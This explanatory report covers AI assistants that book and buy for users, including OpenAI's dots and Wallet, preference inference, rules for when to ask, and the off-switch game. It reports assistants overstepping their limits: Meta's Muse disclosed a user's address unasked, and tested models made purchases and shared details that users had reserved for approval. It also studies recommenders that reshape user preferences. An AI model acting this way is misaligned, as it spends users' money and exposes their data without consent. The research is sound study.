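# Personal AI assistants that book and buy for their users: legal and ethical risks, and how to limit them

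## What these assistants are and how they carry out a task

A personal AI assistant is software built on an AI model that acts for one person through that person's accounts, data and payment methods. That person is the user, and the company that supplies and runs the software is the provider. Several providers released such assistants to the general public in 2026. The assistants can make travel arrangements, watch a price for weeks, pursue a refund and pay for goods. Companies usually call them "agents", a word lawyers have long used for a person with authority to act for another. It is disputed how well the legal rules written for human agents fit AI assistants.

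An assistant differs from a chatbot in three ways. It learns what its user likes and applies that knowledge without being told to each time. It pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. It also makes commitments, which are actions that bind the user or spend money, such as confirming an order. None of these features is new on its own. A music service learns tastes, and a standing order at a bank spends money every month. An assistant combines them, so a guess about the user's taste early in a task can lead to a charge on a card at the end, possibly with nobody checking in between.

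### Ana's weekend away

Suppose a user called Ana asks her assistant to arrange a weekend away, with a hotel room under $300 and a dinner table for four. The hotel and the restaurant are the sellers, and the booking site through which the assistant reaches them is a platform. Ana has said a fair amount about her preference, meaning what she would like to have, but she has not given a date or said whether $300 is the price per night or for the whole stay, whether it includes taxes, or whether she would accept a non-refundable room. She has said almost nothing about her permission, which is how far the assistant may go without asking her.

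The request goes first to a large language model of the kind behind ordinary chatbots. The model receives one long text containing Ana's words, the provider's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the results of any earlier steps. It produces either a message to Ana or a short structured command, such as a hotel search with dates and a maximum price. A surrounding program, not the model, runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or the assistant stops to ask Ana a question.

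The assistant's memory stores notes from earlier conversations and feedback, and gives the model relevant details that Ana did not write, such as that she likes quiet rooms or avoided seafood on her last two trips. Some notes record what Ana told the assistant and others are guesses from her behaviour, but the model receives both as statements about her. She may have no way to tell them apart. OpenAI's assistants, called dots, share memories with its chatbot, ChatGPT. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a consumer-security article that quotes OpenAI's help pages, reports that users cannot currently view or delete individual dot memories. Switching off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but does not remove what the dot has already stored.

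The assistant next uses Ana's connected accounts. It checks her calendar for free weekends and finds an email thread that names the three friends who are coming. An assistant that can read Ana's email can often also send messages in her name. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that a dot can reach more than 4,000 apps.

The assistant uses a browser for any service it has no direct connection to. The model sends the browser commands to open a page, press a button or fill in a form, and the browser returns the page's content. The hotel's description of its rooms therefore ends up in the same text as Ana's request. A dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers, not the user's, and since 2 December 2026 it has been able to sign in to some websites with the user's saved login. If the login comes from the password manager 1Password, the model never receives the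 password. As Xcelcor points out, Ana approves the login once, not at every visit, because the dot stays signed in until the session expires.

The payment method receives a seller, an item and a total, and passes money or proof of payment to the seller. OpenAI released a separate component for this, ChatGPT Wallet, on 13 November 2026. Steele (2026) describes the sequence in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. The user adds a card once. The dot helps to prepare the purchase. The user then reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The Wallet charges the card using a payment token, a substitute for the card number, security code and expiry date, and records the purchase. Neither the merchant nor the dot obtains the real card number, according to 凤凰网科技's news report *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT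 Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026).

Finally, the assistant uses the steps taken to write a report for Ana, giving her the name of the hotel, the price and the time of her table reservation. The model generates this message the same way it generates all its text, and it can leave out the cancellation deadline. A log is a useful second source, and dots have an activity view where the user can open a task and go through its steps.

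Errors can occur at any of these points, and they are common. The most advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of the time on ShellBench, a test of everyday assistant work, according to a November 2026 TechCrunch report relayed by 凤凰网科技. The test draws on more than ten million anonymised real interactions.

### How the features came together

In 1994 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, described early assistants called "interface agents", which learned by watching a person handle email or schedule meetings and gradually took over the repetitive parts. The agent gave each prediction a confidence level, and the user set two thresholds. The agent acted alone above the "do-it" threshold and only made a suggestion when its confidence fell between that and a lower "tell-me" threshold. Assistants that book and buy face the same choice between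 acting and asking, but a mistaken hotel booking costs the user much more than a misfiled email.

In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, which made commitments by telephoning restaurants and hair salons and arranging bookings with the staff. Its voice was so lifelike that critics objected when it didn't disclose that it was a machine. Duplex could handle only a few narrow kinds of call, so it could not have planned Ana's weekend.

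In 2025, browser agents began to take on long, open-ended tasks. OpenAI first had two separate products. Operator could use websites but not analyse data, while Deep Research could do research but not interact with websites. OpenAI merged them into ChatGPT agent in July 2025. One sample request in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) was to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. According to The Decoder, the software had a visual browser, a text browser, a terminal for running commands and connectors to services such as Gmail. It asked for permission before any action with consequences. The product was short-lived, and OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now directs users to its successors.

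### The products of late 2026

Newer products keep working between conversations, whereas a browser agent worked on a task while the user waited. OpenAI's dots, for example, also look for work that nobody has assigned. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026 at its annual developer conference. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that Altman, the company's chief executive, used the event to compare delegating to a dot with delegating to a chief of staff. At first only subscribers to the more expensive plans could have one. Altman explained to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that dots need a lot of computing power and that a limited release would show how people actually use them. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to the cheaper Plus plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a typical errand, in which a dot finds that a television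 its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

How much a dot may do alone depends on the kind of action. TechSpot reports that when a dot does research without being asked, it uses read-only tools, which cannot send messages, change connected apps or control a browser. Any follow-up action has to pass a separate check. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can also write their own rules for what a dot can do by itself. A dot needs approval to sign in to a website or make a purchase, and OpenAI designed dots to ask before making a booking. The user has to take over to change a password or transfer money.

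These safeguards are not equally strong. The Wallet requires a fingerprint or face scan, which the model cannot supply even if it is confused. Booking a restaurant table usually involves no payment, so the Wallet isn't used, and Ana depends on the separate check and on the dot asking her first, as OpenAI designed it to. Much the same could happen with the hotel if it has her card on file and the dot is already signed in. OpenAI's concerns at the time of the launch suggest that it was worried about this weaker kind of safeguard. The day before the launch, it held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions.

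According to 凤凰网科技, relaying TechCrunch, OpenAI launched dots in response to three assistants already in use: Instinct, Fo and Meta's Muse. Muse shops, makes telephone calls and writes to strangers. TechSpot reports that Muse gave a user's home address to a person on Facebook Marketplace, without the user's permission, and invited that person over. No money changed hands, so an approval step for payments alone would not have prevented this.

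The approval steps may change. In June 2026, OpenAI and the card network Visa announced a plan that could eventually let the assistant pay without a manual checkout each time. Users would set spending caps, restrict merchants and choose when the assistant must ask for approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). When OpenAI released the Wallet, it said it expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, by approving them in advance within limits on amount, category or period. A signed digital record of such limits is called a mandate.

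### Who uses them, and who would let them buy

The potential audience is very large. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion a week, and Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) counts nearly 100 million who pay. These figures cover all of ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to how many people have a dot or have bought something through one. Earlier attempts to sell inside the chatbot did not go well. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in the autumn of 2025 and soon moved away from it.

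In a poll of 25,590 people in 16 countries by the consulting firm Accenture, most would delegate routine shopping tasks to an assistant, but few would let it buy on its own (cited in Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026, *Preference Is Not Permission*). *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for three degrees of delegation. Of the respondents, 74% would let the assistant carry out a specific instruction, such as returning a pair of shoes or renewing a subscription. Some 32% would let it choose what to buy within a budget if they could check the choice before paying. Only 9% would let it complete the purchase alone, even within limits they had set.

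Willingness also varies with the thing for sale:

| Type of purchase | Carries out an instruction | Chooses, and the user approves | Buys alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, telecoms, utilities | 78.9% | 36.1% | 12.5% |
| Groceries, medicines, household goods | 74.4% | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Snacks, takeaway food, alcohol | 74.0% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| Beauty, fashion, electronics | 70.1% | 30.2% | 8.1% |
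| Hotels and flights | 68.8% | 29.5% | 7.0% |

Ana's hotel is in the bottom row, where about one person in fourteen would leave the whole purchase to the assistant. Wright and colleagues attribute the pattern more to what a task means to people than to how difficult it is. People hand over what feels like a chore and keep what they care about. One participant in Hong Kong would let an assistant buy the plane tickets but not pick the hotel room, because they cared about the view.

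The answers are statements of intention, mostly about something the respondents had never used, and Accenture advises brands on this shift. The 74% covers renewals and reorders, which are also commitments, so people seem to distinguish between purchases they have asked for and purchases the assistant has picked, rather than simply between looking and buying. Gartner (2026), a research firm, supports the low figure for autonomous buying. It concluded that consumers want help with comparing prices and narrowing choices but wish to keep the final decision. In its survey of 846 Americans, 54% of those who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase had to double-check its accuracy. Attitudes may soften with experience, since 31% of Accenture's respondents said that trying it on cheap, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable. For now, about a third of people accept the degree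 of delegation in the Wallet, which checks every payment with the user, and 9% accept the degree in the pre-approved purchases that OpenAI envisions.

Suppose Ana's assistant books a non-refundable room at $289 a night, and the trip is then cancelled. The legal questions are whether the booking was lawful and whether it binds her. The ethical question is whether it was right, given what it did to Ana, her friends and the hotel. The consent question is whether she agreed to the booking or the assistant treated her preference for a room under $300 as permission to buy one. These questions can have different answers. A booking can bind Ana even though she never meant to allow it, and she can knowingly approve one that treats somebody else badly.

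## How an assistant learns what its user wants

Ana asked for a hotel room under $300. She did not say whether she would rather be near the old town or the station, or how much more she would pay for a room away from the lift. Her assistant has to fill in these gaps before it can rank hotels. It can use what Ana has said she prefers, or infer her preferences from what she has done. These preferences affect which rooms it considers, but they do not give it permission to book one.

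A stated preference, such as "I like quiet rooms", reaches the model as a note from the assistant's memory. The software typically selects the note because it resembles the new request. The note has a clear source in Ana's own words, which is an advantage. But people state only a fraction of what they care about, and their answers depend on how they are asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between paths for a vehicle. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" shifted the answers significantly, though not in the intended direction.

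### Inferring a preference from choices

Inference starts from the user's record of bookings, purchases and rejected suggestions. Researchers often model such choices with the logit rule, which assumes that people tend to choose what they value most but sometimes do not. The probability that a person chooses option i is

P(i) = exp(b·u(i)) / sum over j of exp(b·u(j))

Here u(i) is the utility of option i, a number that represents how much the person values it, and exp is the exponential function. The sum runs over every option j the person could have chosen, including i. The number b measures how reliably the person picks what they value most. If b is zero, every option is equally likely, and as b grows, the probability that they pick the option they value most approaches 1.

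The assistant cannot observe u. It can, however, consider several descriptions of the user, give each a probability, and revise those probabilities after every choice with Bayes' rule:

P(k | choice) = P(choice | k)·P(k) / sum over m of P(choice | m)·P(m)

P(k) is the probability of description k before the choice, P(choice | k) comes from the logit rule, and the sum runs over all descriptions m under consideration.

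Suppose Ana is either price-minded or comfort-minded, and the assistant starts with even odds. Given two hotels, a price-minded person picks the cheaper one with probability 0.9. (The logit rule gives this figure if b is 1 and the cheaper hotel is worth 2.2 units more to that person.) A comfort-minded person picks it with probability 0.3. Ana chose the cheaper hotel on each of her last three trips. A price-minded person would do that with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and a comfort-minded person with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. The ratio is 27 to 1, so the assistant should now be about 96% sure that Ana is price-minded.

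But suppose those were business trips, and Ana's employer had capped the price so that only the cheaper hotel qualified. The sum in the logit rule then has a single term, so both kinds of person choose the cheaper hotel with probability 1, and the odds stay even. The receipts would be the same with or without the cap. If the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that a cap applied to all three trips, it should be about 63% sure that Ana is price-minded.

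An assistant therefore cannot identify a preference from behaviour without a model of the circumstances, such as who was paying, who else was coming and which options the person noticed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping kept them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, mistakes about the available options often did no harm, and the median loss was zero for every kind of mistake tested. In a minority of cases the loss was large, and in the most extreme the learner moved towards the opposite of the true preference. The worst results came when the person's best option was unavailable to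 them and the learner also overlooked some options that were available. Ana's employer creates the first of these conditions by ruling out the comfortable hotel.

An assistant built on a language model normally reads notes and receipts and generates a plausible guess instead of carrying out this calculation. Researchers use the calculation to judge how good such guesses are. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), for example, compares language models with an ideal Bayesian assistant that recommends flights to a user whose preferences are hidden. An assistant can also combine the two methods. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), the software represents the user's taste as a set of weights on features such as price and airline, and updates the weights after each thing the user says. Since a remark about one flight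 is evidence of what the user wants in others, the software can choose among flights the user has never mentioned.

### An assistant that is uncertain about its user's goal

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's preferences by watching what they do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a person who makes coffee efficiently doesn't teach an onlooker much. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare beans are, and a good learner would ask what the unfamiliar button does. The paper therefore models preference learning as a game between a human and a robot.

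The human's preferences are a parameter, θ, that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ. At each step both players act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot therefore does well only by giving the human what they want, so it gains from learning θ even though nobody programmed learning as a separate goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current situation and its current probabilities for θ, so in theory it does not need the whole history of the interaction.

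The same reasoning gives the human a motive to teach, as the paper's office-supplies example shows. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the human and a staple 0.49. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips. A robot that assumed the human was only maximising the value of those two items would then make 90 more paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but a robot that infers near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ana would be doing something similar if she turned down a tolerable room and explained why, because the explanation would improve every later search. A system that assumes each of her choices only reflects her taste will misinterpret the choices she makes to teach it.

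The original theory makes the strong assumptions that the user knows their own preferences, behaves rationally, and has preferences that stay fixed. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the assumption of rationality and made larger problems solvable. The theory also assumes that user and assistant have the same interests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a human employee has desires of their own, whereas a machine goes wrong only because it lacks information about what people want. That may be true of the machine, but a commercial assistant also has a provider, which still has an interest in earning a commission however well the assistant knows Ana.

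### When the user's preferences change

Ana may have liked late dinners until she had a baby. Three benchmarks published in 2026 test how assistants handle old preferences like this one. Each uses long, simulated conversation histories for which the researchers know the right answer.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The paper tests each system with three kinds of question: asking directly whether the user still cycles to work, asking for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and asking for a commuting plan without mentioning bicycles or injuries.

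The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. When the new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lives, Gemini recognised the change 92% of the time when asked directly and applied it to an ordinary request 71% of the time, but it rejected only 30% of questions that assumed the outdated fact. It did worse on all three when the change was indirect, as with the broken leg.

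Separate memory software mostly scored below 20%. Chao and colleagues traced the problem in LightMem, the best existing product they tested, to a failure to update old notes. When new information arrived, LightMem often found the related old notes but marked only 3.3% of them as needing an update. They then built a prototype that checks which older notes are still valid whenever it stores something new. This raised a small model's overall score from 8.7% to 68%, mainly because the model got much better at recognising outdated facts and rejecting questions that assumed them. On ordinary requests, which are the closest to booking a hotel, it scored only 32% for direct changes and 43% for indirect ones. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a later repair method that raised the score on STALE from 0.686 to 0.736 but did not improve results on a harder set of questions.

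*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models track changes in a user's preferences. In one example, a simulated user who likes philosophical discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but mentions only the new job. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. For each question, the model must choose which of five replies suits the user now. Where a preference has changed, the options usually include a reply that fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%.

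The low scores are only partly due to changing preferences. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history, which makes the whole test hard, and the 25 models averaged only 2.7 percentage points worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. In a smaller experiment with 200 questions, the researchers gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and a version of Gemini 4, only the relevant conversations. The models did no better than with the full history, but adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points. This suggests that they had trouble inferring the change, even from the relevant conversations. People given the old preference and the conversation about the life event could usually infer the new preference. A majority of three annotators picked the intended one in 86.7% of 60 cases.

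Discarding preferences after every life event would also be a mistake. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate, before and after a planned event, the preferences it might affect. Only 17.5% of the events produced a large shift in several preferences at once. An assistant that learns about Ana's new job therefore has reason to check whether she still wants cheap hotels, rather than assume that she doesn't.

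*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six memory systems on three kinds of conflict in the information about a user. In the first, a preference or circumstance has changed. In the second, a later remark is false. In the third, two preferences are both true under different conditions, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The histories of the 12 simulated users averaged about 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The figures are the percentage of questions each system answered correctly.

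| Memory system | Real change | Later false remark | Depends on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 38 | 44 | 84 |
| Letta | 40 | 22 | 84 |
| A-Mem | 36 | 26 | 71 |
| Mem0 | 12 | 19 | 77 |
| Memobase | 41 | 42 | 24 |
| LangMem | 50 | 19 | 16 |

LangMem was the best at following real changes in preferences and the worst at remembering the conditions attached to them. Such a system might learn that Ana wants cheap hotels for work, then comfortable ones for weekends, and lose track of which is which. The changes in this test were explicit, so stating a new preference clearly is not always enough. Stating it seems to work better when the assistant's notes are short and dated. In simulated bookings with such notes, *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) found that an older, conflicting note raised violations of the user's current requirement only from 19% to 21%.

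### Impulses, lock-in and influence

Even a perfect record of Ana's behaviour would not show which of her preferences the assistant should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user called Alice who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The logit rule treats departures from what a person values most as random slips, but Alice's lapses may not be random. If she gives in whenever she is tired, the assistant will record a strong taste for fast food and start suggesting it when she is tired. Yet an assistant that always enforced the earlier instruction would be overruling an adult about her own dinner. Alice could settle which request takes priority by telling the assistant in advance whether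 she may change her mind on the spot.

What an assistant learns from past choices can also limit later ones. Suppose the assistant is 96% sure that Ana is price-minded, so it shows her only cheap hotels. She books one, then another. If the assistant treats these as free choices between cheap and comfortable hotels, its confidence rises to 99.6%, although she never saw a comfortable one. This is the same mistake as with the employer's price cap, except that here the assistant imposed the restriction. Ana may also come to want less because she has seen only cheap hotels. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies research on media habits to assistants and warns that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. This feedback does not always escalate, because other experiences counteract it, but it can cause harm even when the user and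 the assistant are both pursuing reasonable goals.

More seriously, the assistant may change the preferences it is supposed to serve. If a provider trains an assistant to maximise Alice's satisfaction, Carroll and colleagues argue, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content, but in a way that would have horrified her earlier self. In their simplest model, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first exposure scores −100 by his current preferences, but it changes those preferences so that each later exposure scores +100. Over any period longer than two steps, the system gets the highest total by changing his preferences. This incentive can arise without anyone intending it, because each moment is judged by the preferences Bob has at that moment.

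Carroll and colleagues examined eight rules for choosing which preferences should count and found a flaw in each. Judging everything by a user's final preferences gives the system even more reason to change them, because the user's original objections no longer count. Judging by the initial preferences can trap the user in views they would otherwise have outgrown. Judging by the preferences the user would have developed without the system rules out beneficial influence, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist. The most cautious rule allows an action only if the user would rate the result at least as highly as having no assistant, under every set of preferences they might come to hold. In many situations, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Planning over shorter periods doesn't solve the problem either, because clickbait works immediately.

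These deliberately simple models prove that the failures are possible, but they do not measure how often a booking assistant would cause them. A taste for chain hotels is also less worrying than a belief in conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the system may influence a person's preferences, but only within limits. The system would measure how far the preferences had moved, with one limit on the change in any single step and another on the total change over a period. This would permit gradual learning and block a rapid conversion. Someone would still have to set the limits and decide what the person's preferences would have been without the system's influence. The method also depends on measuring preferences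 accurately, which is difficult if a small change in the wording of a question alters the answers.

### Learned preferences compared with forms and defaults

Alternatively, Ana can fill in a form, and the assistant can use default settings for anything she leaves blank. A form is easy to inspect and correct, and it avoids mistaking a choice she made while tired one evening for a lasting preference. But she has to weigh price against quiet before she has seen any hotels. The form's wording can influence her answers, and they go out of date unless she remembers to revise them. The default settings are chosen by somebody else, and most people never check them.

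Learning can also capture differences between people that a few settings would miss. Shimizu and colleagues tested this on the related question of how far a person would let an assistant go with a purchase. Fifteen people played customers and judged shopping and hotel scenarios. A simple learning program trained on 30 to 40 of a person's judgments predicted their other judgments with a median accuracy of 0.79. It outperformed all 80 combinations of model and standing instruction that the researchers tried, even when they picked the best one for each person afterwards. The sample was small, the participants were playing a role, and accuracy for individuals ranged from 0.61 to 0.93. Still, the result supports learning from a person's own decisions over choosing the best available preset.

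There is a stronger case for letting users correct what an assistant learns about them. The HorizonBench result suggests that a correction can be short, since a single sentence recovered much of what the models had failed to infer. An assistant could tell Ana that it has been choosing cheap hotels because of three bookings last year, and she could reply that her employer was paying, which the receipts didn't show.

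Forms and questions also remain useful at the start. What Shimizu and colleagues' program learned about a person did not transfer between buying clothes and choosing hotels. When Ana first asks her assistant for something new, such as a rental car, it has almost nothing to learn from, so it will learn more by asking her directly than by looking at her past purchases.

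## Deciding when to act and when to ask

An assistant that knows exactly what its user likes may still lack permission to buy it. Shimizu and colleagues asked people to judge purchases in which the item suited the customer, the product information settled the customer's main concern, the price was normal, the seller accepted returns and there was no hurry. Even so, people allowed the assistant to buy on its own in only 26 of the 63 judgments. In 33 they wanted it to ask first, and in 4 they did not want it to buy at all.

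The assistant needs a way to decide which actions are worth asking Ana about. If it asked about every one, answering could take her longer than booking the weekend herself.

### A rule for asking

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft research system that read the email a user had opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then opened the calendar, asked whether to open it, or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected utility (the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). A question briefly delayed users who wanted the calendar, but it annoyed the others less than an unwanted window would. The best choice therefore changed from doing nothing to asking, and then to acting, as the probability rose. Maes's assistants had the same two thresholds,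 and Horvitz showed how to calculate them from the values of the outcomes.

The same approach gives a simple rule for purchases. Let p be the probability that Ana would approve a booking, G the gain if she would, L the loss if she would not, and c the cost of interrupting her. If the assistant books without asking, the expected value is

pG − (1 − p)L

If it asks, it books only when she says yes, but she bears the cost of the interruption either way:

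pG − c

Asking is better when the expected loss from a wrong booking, (1 − p)L, is greater than the burden of asking, c, where p is the probability that the booking is right and L is the loss if it is wrong.

Suppose the assistant estimates a 95% chance that Ana would approve a room. A good booking is worth $20 to her, and the time and attention she spends answering a question are worth $2. If the room is non-refundable and a mistake would cost $120, booking at once is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 120 = $13 and asking is worth 0.95 × 20 − 2 = $17, so the assistant should ask. If the room is refundable and a mistake would cost only $10, the same 95% estimate makes booking at once worth $18.50, while asking is still worth $17, so the assistant should book. It should skip the question only if its estimate is above 98.3% for the non-refundable room or above 80% for the refundable one.

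The gain G appears in both expressions and cancels out, so how much Ana would enjoy a room is no reason to act without asking her. G matters only when the assistant is choosing between asking and dropping the idea. Asking is then worthwhile if pG is greater than c, which here means that p is above 10%.

The assistant can also reduce L and c. Horvitz recommended doing less, but doing it correctly, when a system is unsure what the user wants. A booking assistant could reduce L by reserving a refundable room at a slightly higher price, so that Ana can switch later. It could also reduce c by saving its questions for when she isn't busy. LookOut let users set these numbers or the thresholds themselves, which makes sense because people value their time and money differently.

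Nobody knows these numbers exactly, and a language model may be far too confident in its guess about p. The loss should also include harm to other people, such as the friends who would share the bill. And the rule assumes that Ana reads the question, understands it and answers correctly, which is often untrue.

### The off-switch game

A related problem is whether a machine that pursues its user's interests has any reason to let the user stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models this with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The action's value to the human is U, which the robot does not know for certain. Switching off has a value of zero, and waiting carries no penalty.

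A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. A robot that waits therefore keeps every possible gain and avoids every possible loss, so waiting is never worse than acting. For Ana's non-refundable room, waiting is worth $19 and acting is worth $13. The $6 difference is (1 − p)L, the expected loss from a wrong booking. Under the asking rule, the assistant weighs this benefit against the burden of interrupting the user, which the game sets to zero.

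The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgment. A robot that was certain of U would learn nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error would be a reason not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors unrealistic, and worked out the robot's best choice without them.

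*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) found that a machine can have new reasons to bypass the human when each sees only some of the facts. Booking assistants are often in this position. The assistant has read the cancellation terms and Ana has not, while Ana knows that one of her friends may drop out. Her answer is more useful if the assistant includes the cancellation terms in its question.

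### What people would allow and what models buy

Shimizu and colleagues tested whether language models stop where people want them to. They wrote 270 cases about clothes and hotel rooms, mostly by taking a favourable case and changing one thing. They varied four factors: how well the product information settled the customer's main concern, whether the customer could undo the purchase, how the price compared with the customer's limit, and how urgent the purchase seemed. For each case they saw, fifteen people chose the most they would let an assistant do: not buy, ask first, or buy automatically. Sixteen models received the cases under five standing instructions, ranging from "buy only if certain, else ask" to "just buy the best match".

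When information was missing or contradictory, the models almost never bought an item under the most cautious instruction. Under the most permissive, they declined only about 60% of the time on average. The Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 still declined in nearly every case, while smaller models such as GPT-5-mini almost always bought. Non-refundable hotel bookings, for which a question is most valuable under the asking rule, were a problem for more of the models. The share of these bookings that the models declined to make automatically fell from 81% to 10% as the instructions became more permissive.

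Under the more permissive instructions, models bought at nearly the same rate whether the item cost 12% or 90% of the customer's limit, but almost never when it cost more than the limit. Stating a limit therefore helps a great deal, although a cap enforced by the payment system doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model bought even though it had reported that the evidence was missing or conflicting. The researchers then had a separate, cheaper model check the evidence before each purchase. Under the most permissive instruction, this stopped every purchase on weak evidence and required 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the assistant had always asked. However, the researchers had written the gaps in the evidence into the test cases, and gaps on a real hotel's website would be harder to spot.

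In another test, the models were told that the customer had delegated the purchase and did not want to be disturbed unless truly necessary. They bought in 39% to 87% of the cases in which a person had not allowed an automatic purchase. Adding a short description of that person's limits reduced the range to 11% to 48%, but it also raised the share of permitted purchases the models failed to make from 15% to 36%.

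No single limit would have suited all fifteen people. Their agreement with one another was about 0.25, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The differences were partly predictable, which is how the learning program described earlier reached its median accuracy of 0.79. One person judged all 270 cases. A program trained on that person's judgments about either clothes or hotels was right 83% to 91% of the time on the same type of purchase, but only 31% to 32% of the time on the other type, no better than guessing among three answers.

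The participants were role-playing, so no money was at stake. They would have allowed an automatic purchase in 50% of the hotel judgments and 25% of the clothing judgments, whereas hotels and flights came last in Accenture's poll. The answers seem to depend heavily on how researchers ask. Nobody judged the same case twice, so some of the apparent differences between people may be passing moods. The study is better evidence that permission is personal and separate from taste than of what any real user would allow.

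### Asking the right questions during a whole booking

A real booking involves several decisions about permission, including which details to put in the form. *SovereignPA-Bench*, which Liu released in July 2026 and later rebuilt from scratch, tests the whole sequence. It has 192 situations, from booking flights to applying for apartments. Each model goes through every situation once as a control and nine more times, each with one change, such as a sponsored label or a form that requests too much data. Since everything else stays the same, Liu can attribute a consistent difference in behaviour to that change.

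Liu counts an assistant as successful if it places the order the user would have placed, shares only the details the service needs, obtains consent and approval where the user's instructions require them, and reports truthfully. Liu separately counts unnecessary questions as a measure of burden. A simple rule-based program succeeded every time without asking any unnecessary questions. Another program also succeeded every time by asking before every step, but it averaged 2.12 unnecessary questions per booking.

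The 17 language models succeeded in 2% to 82% of bookings. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Liu did not test closed frontier models like those behind OpenAI's dots, so the figures are weak evidence of how often such products fail.

More successful models tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions (the correlation was −0.67). This was partly because the smallest models got stuck repeating the same question, but the correlation was still −0.61 without the two models that did this most. The best model asked 82% of the questions it should have asked, and the worst asked 6%. Telling two of the models to ask when unsure did not significantly improve their success, which suggests that their main problem was recognising when they needed to ask.

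In 22% of the control bookings, the assistant submitted a personal detail without asking the user, who had told it to ask first. Across all the bookings, nearly every such violation involved a detail that the service needed and the simulated user would have agreed to share. Under the asking rule, such a question would be a waste of time, since p is close to 1. But the user had reserved the decision, perhaps because they wanted to know who received their passport number. An explicit instruction to ask should therefore override the calculation.

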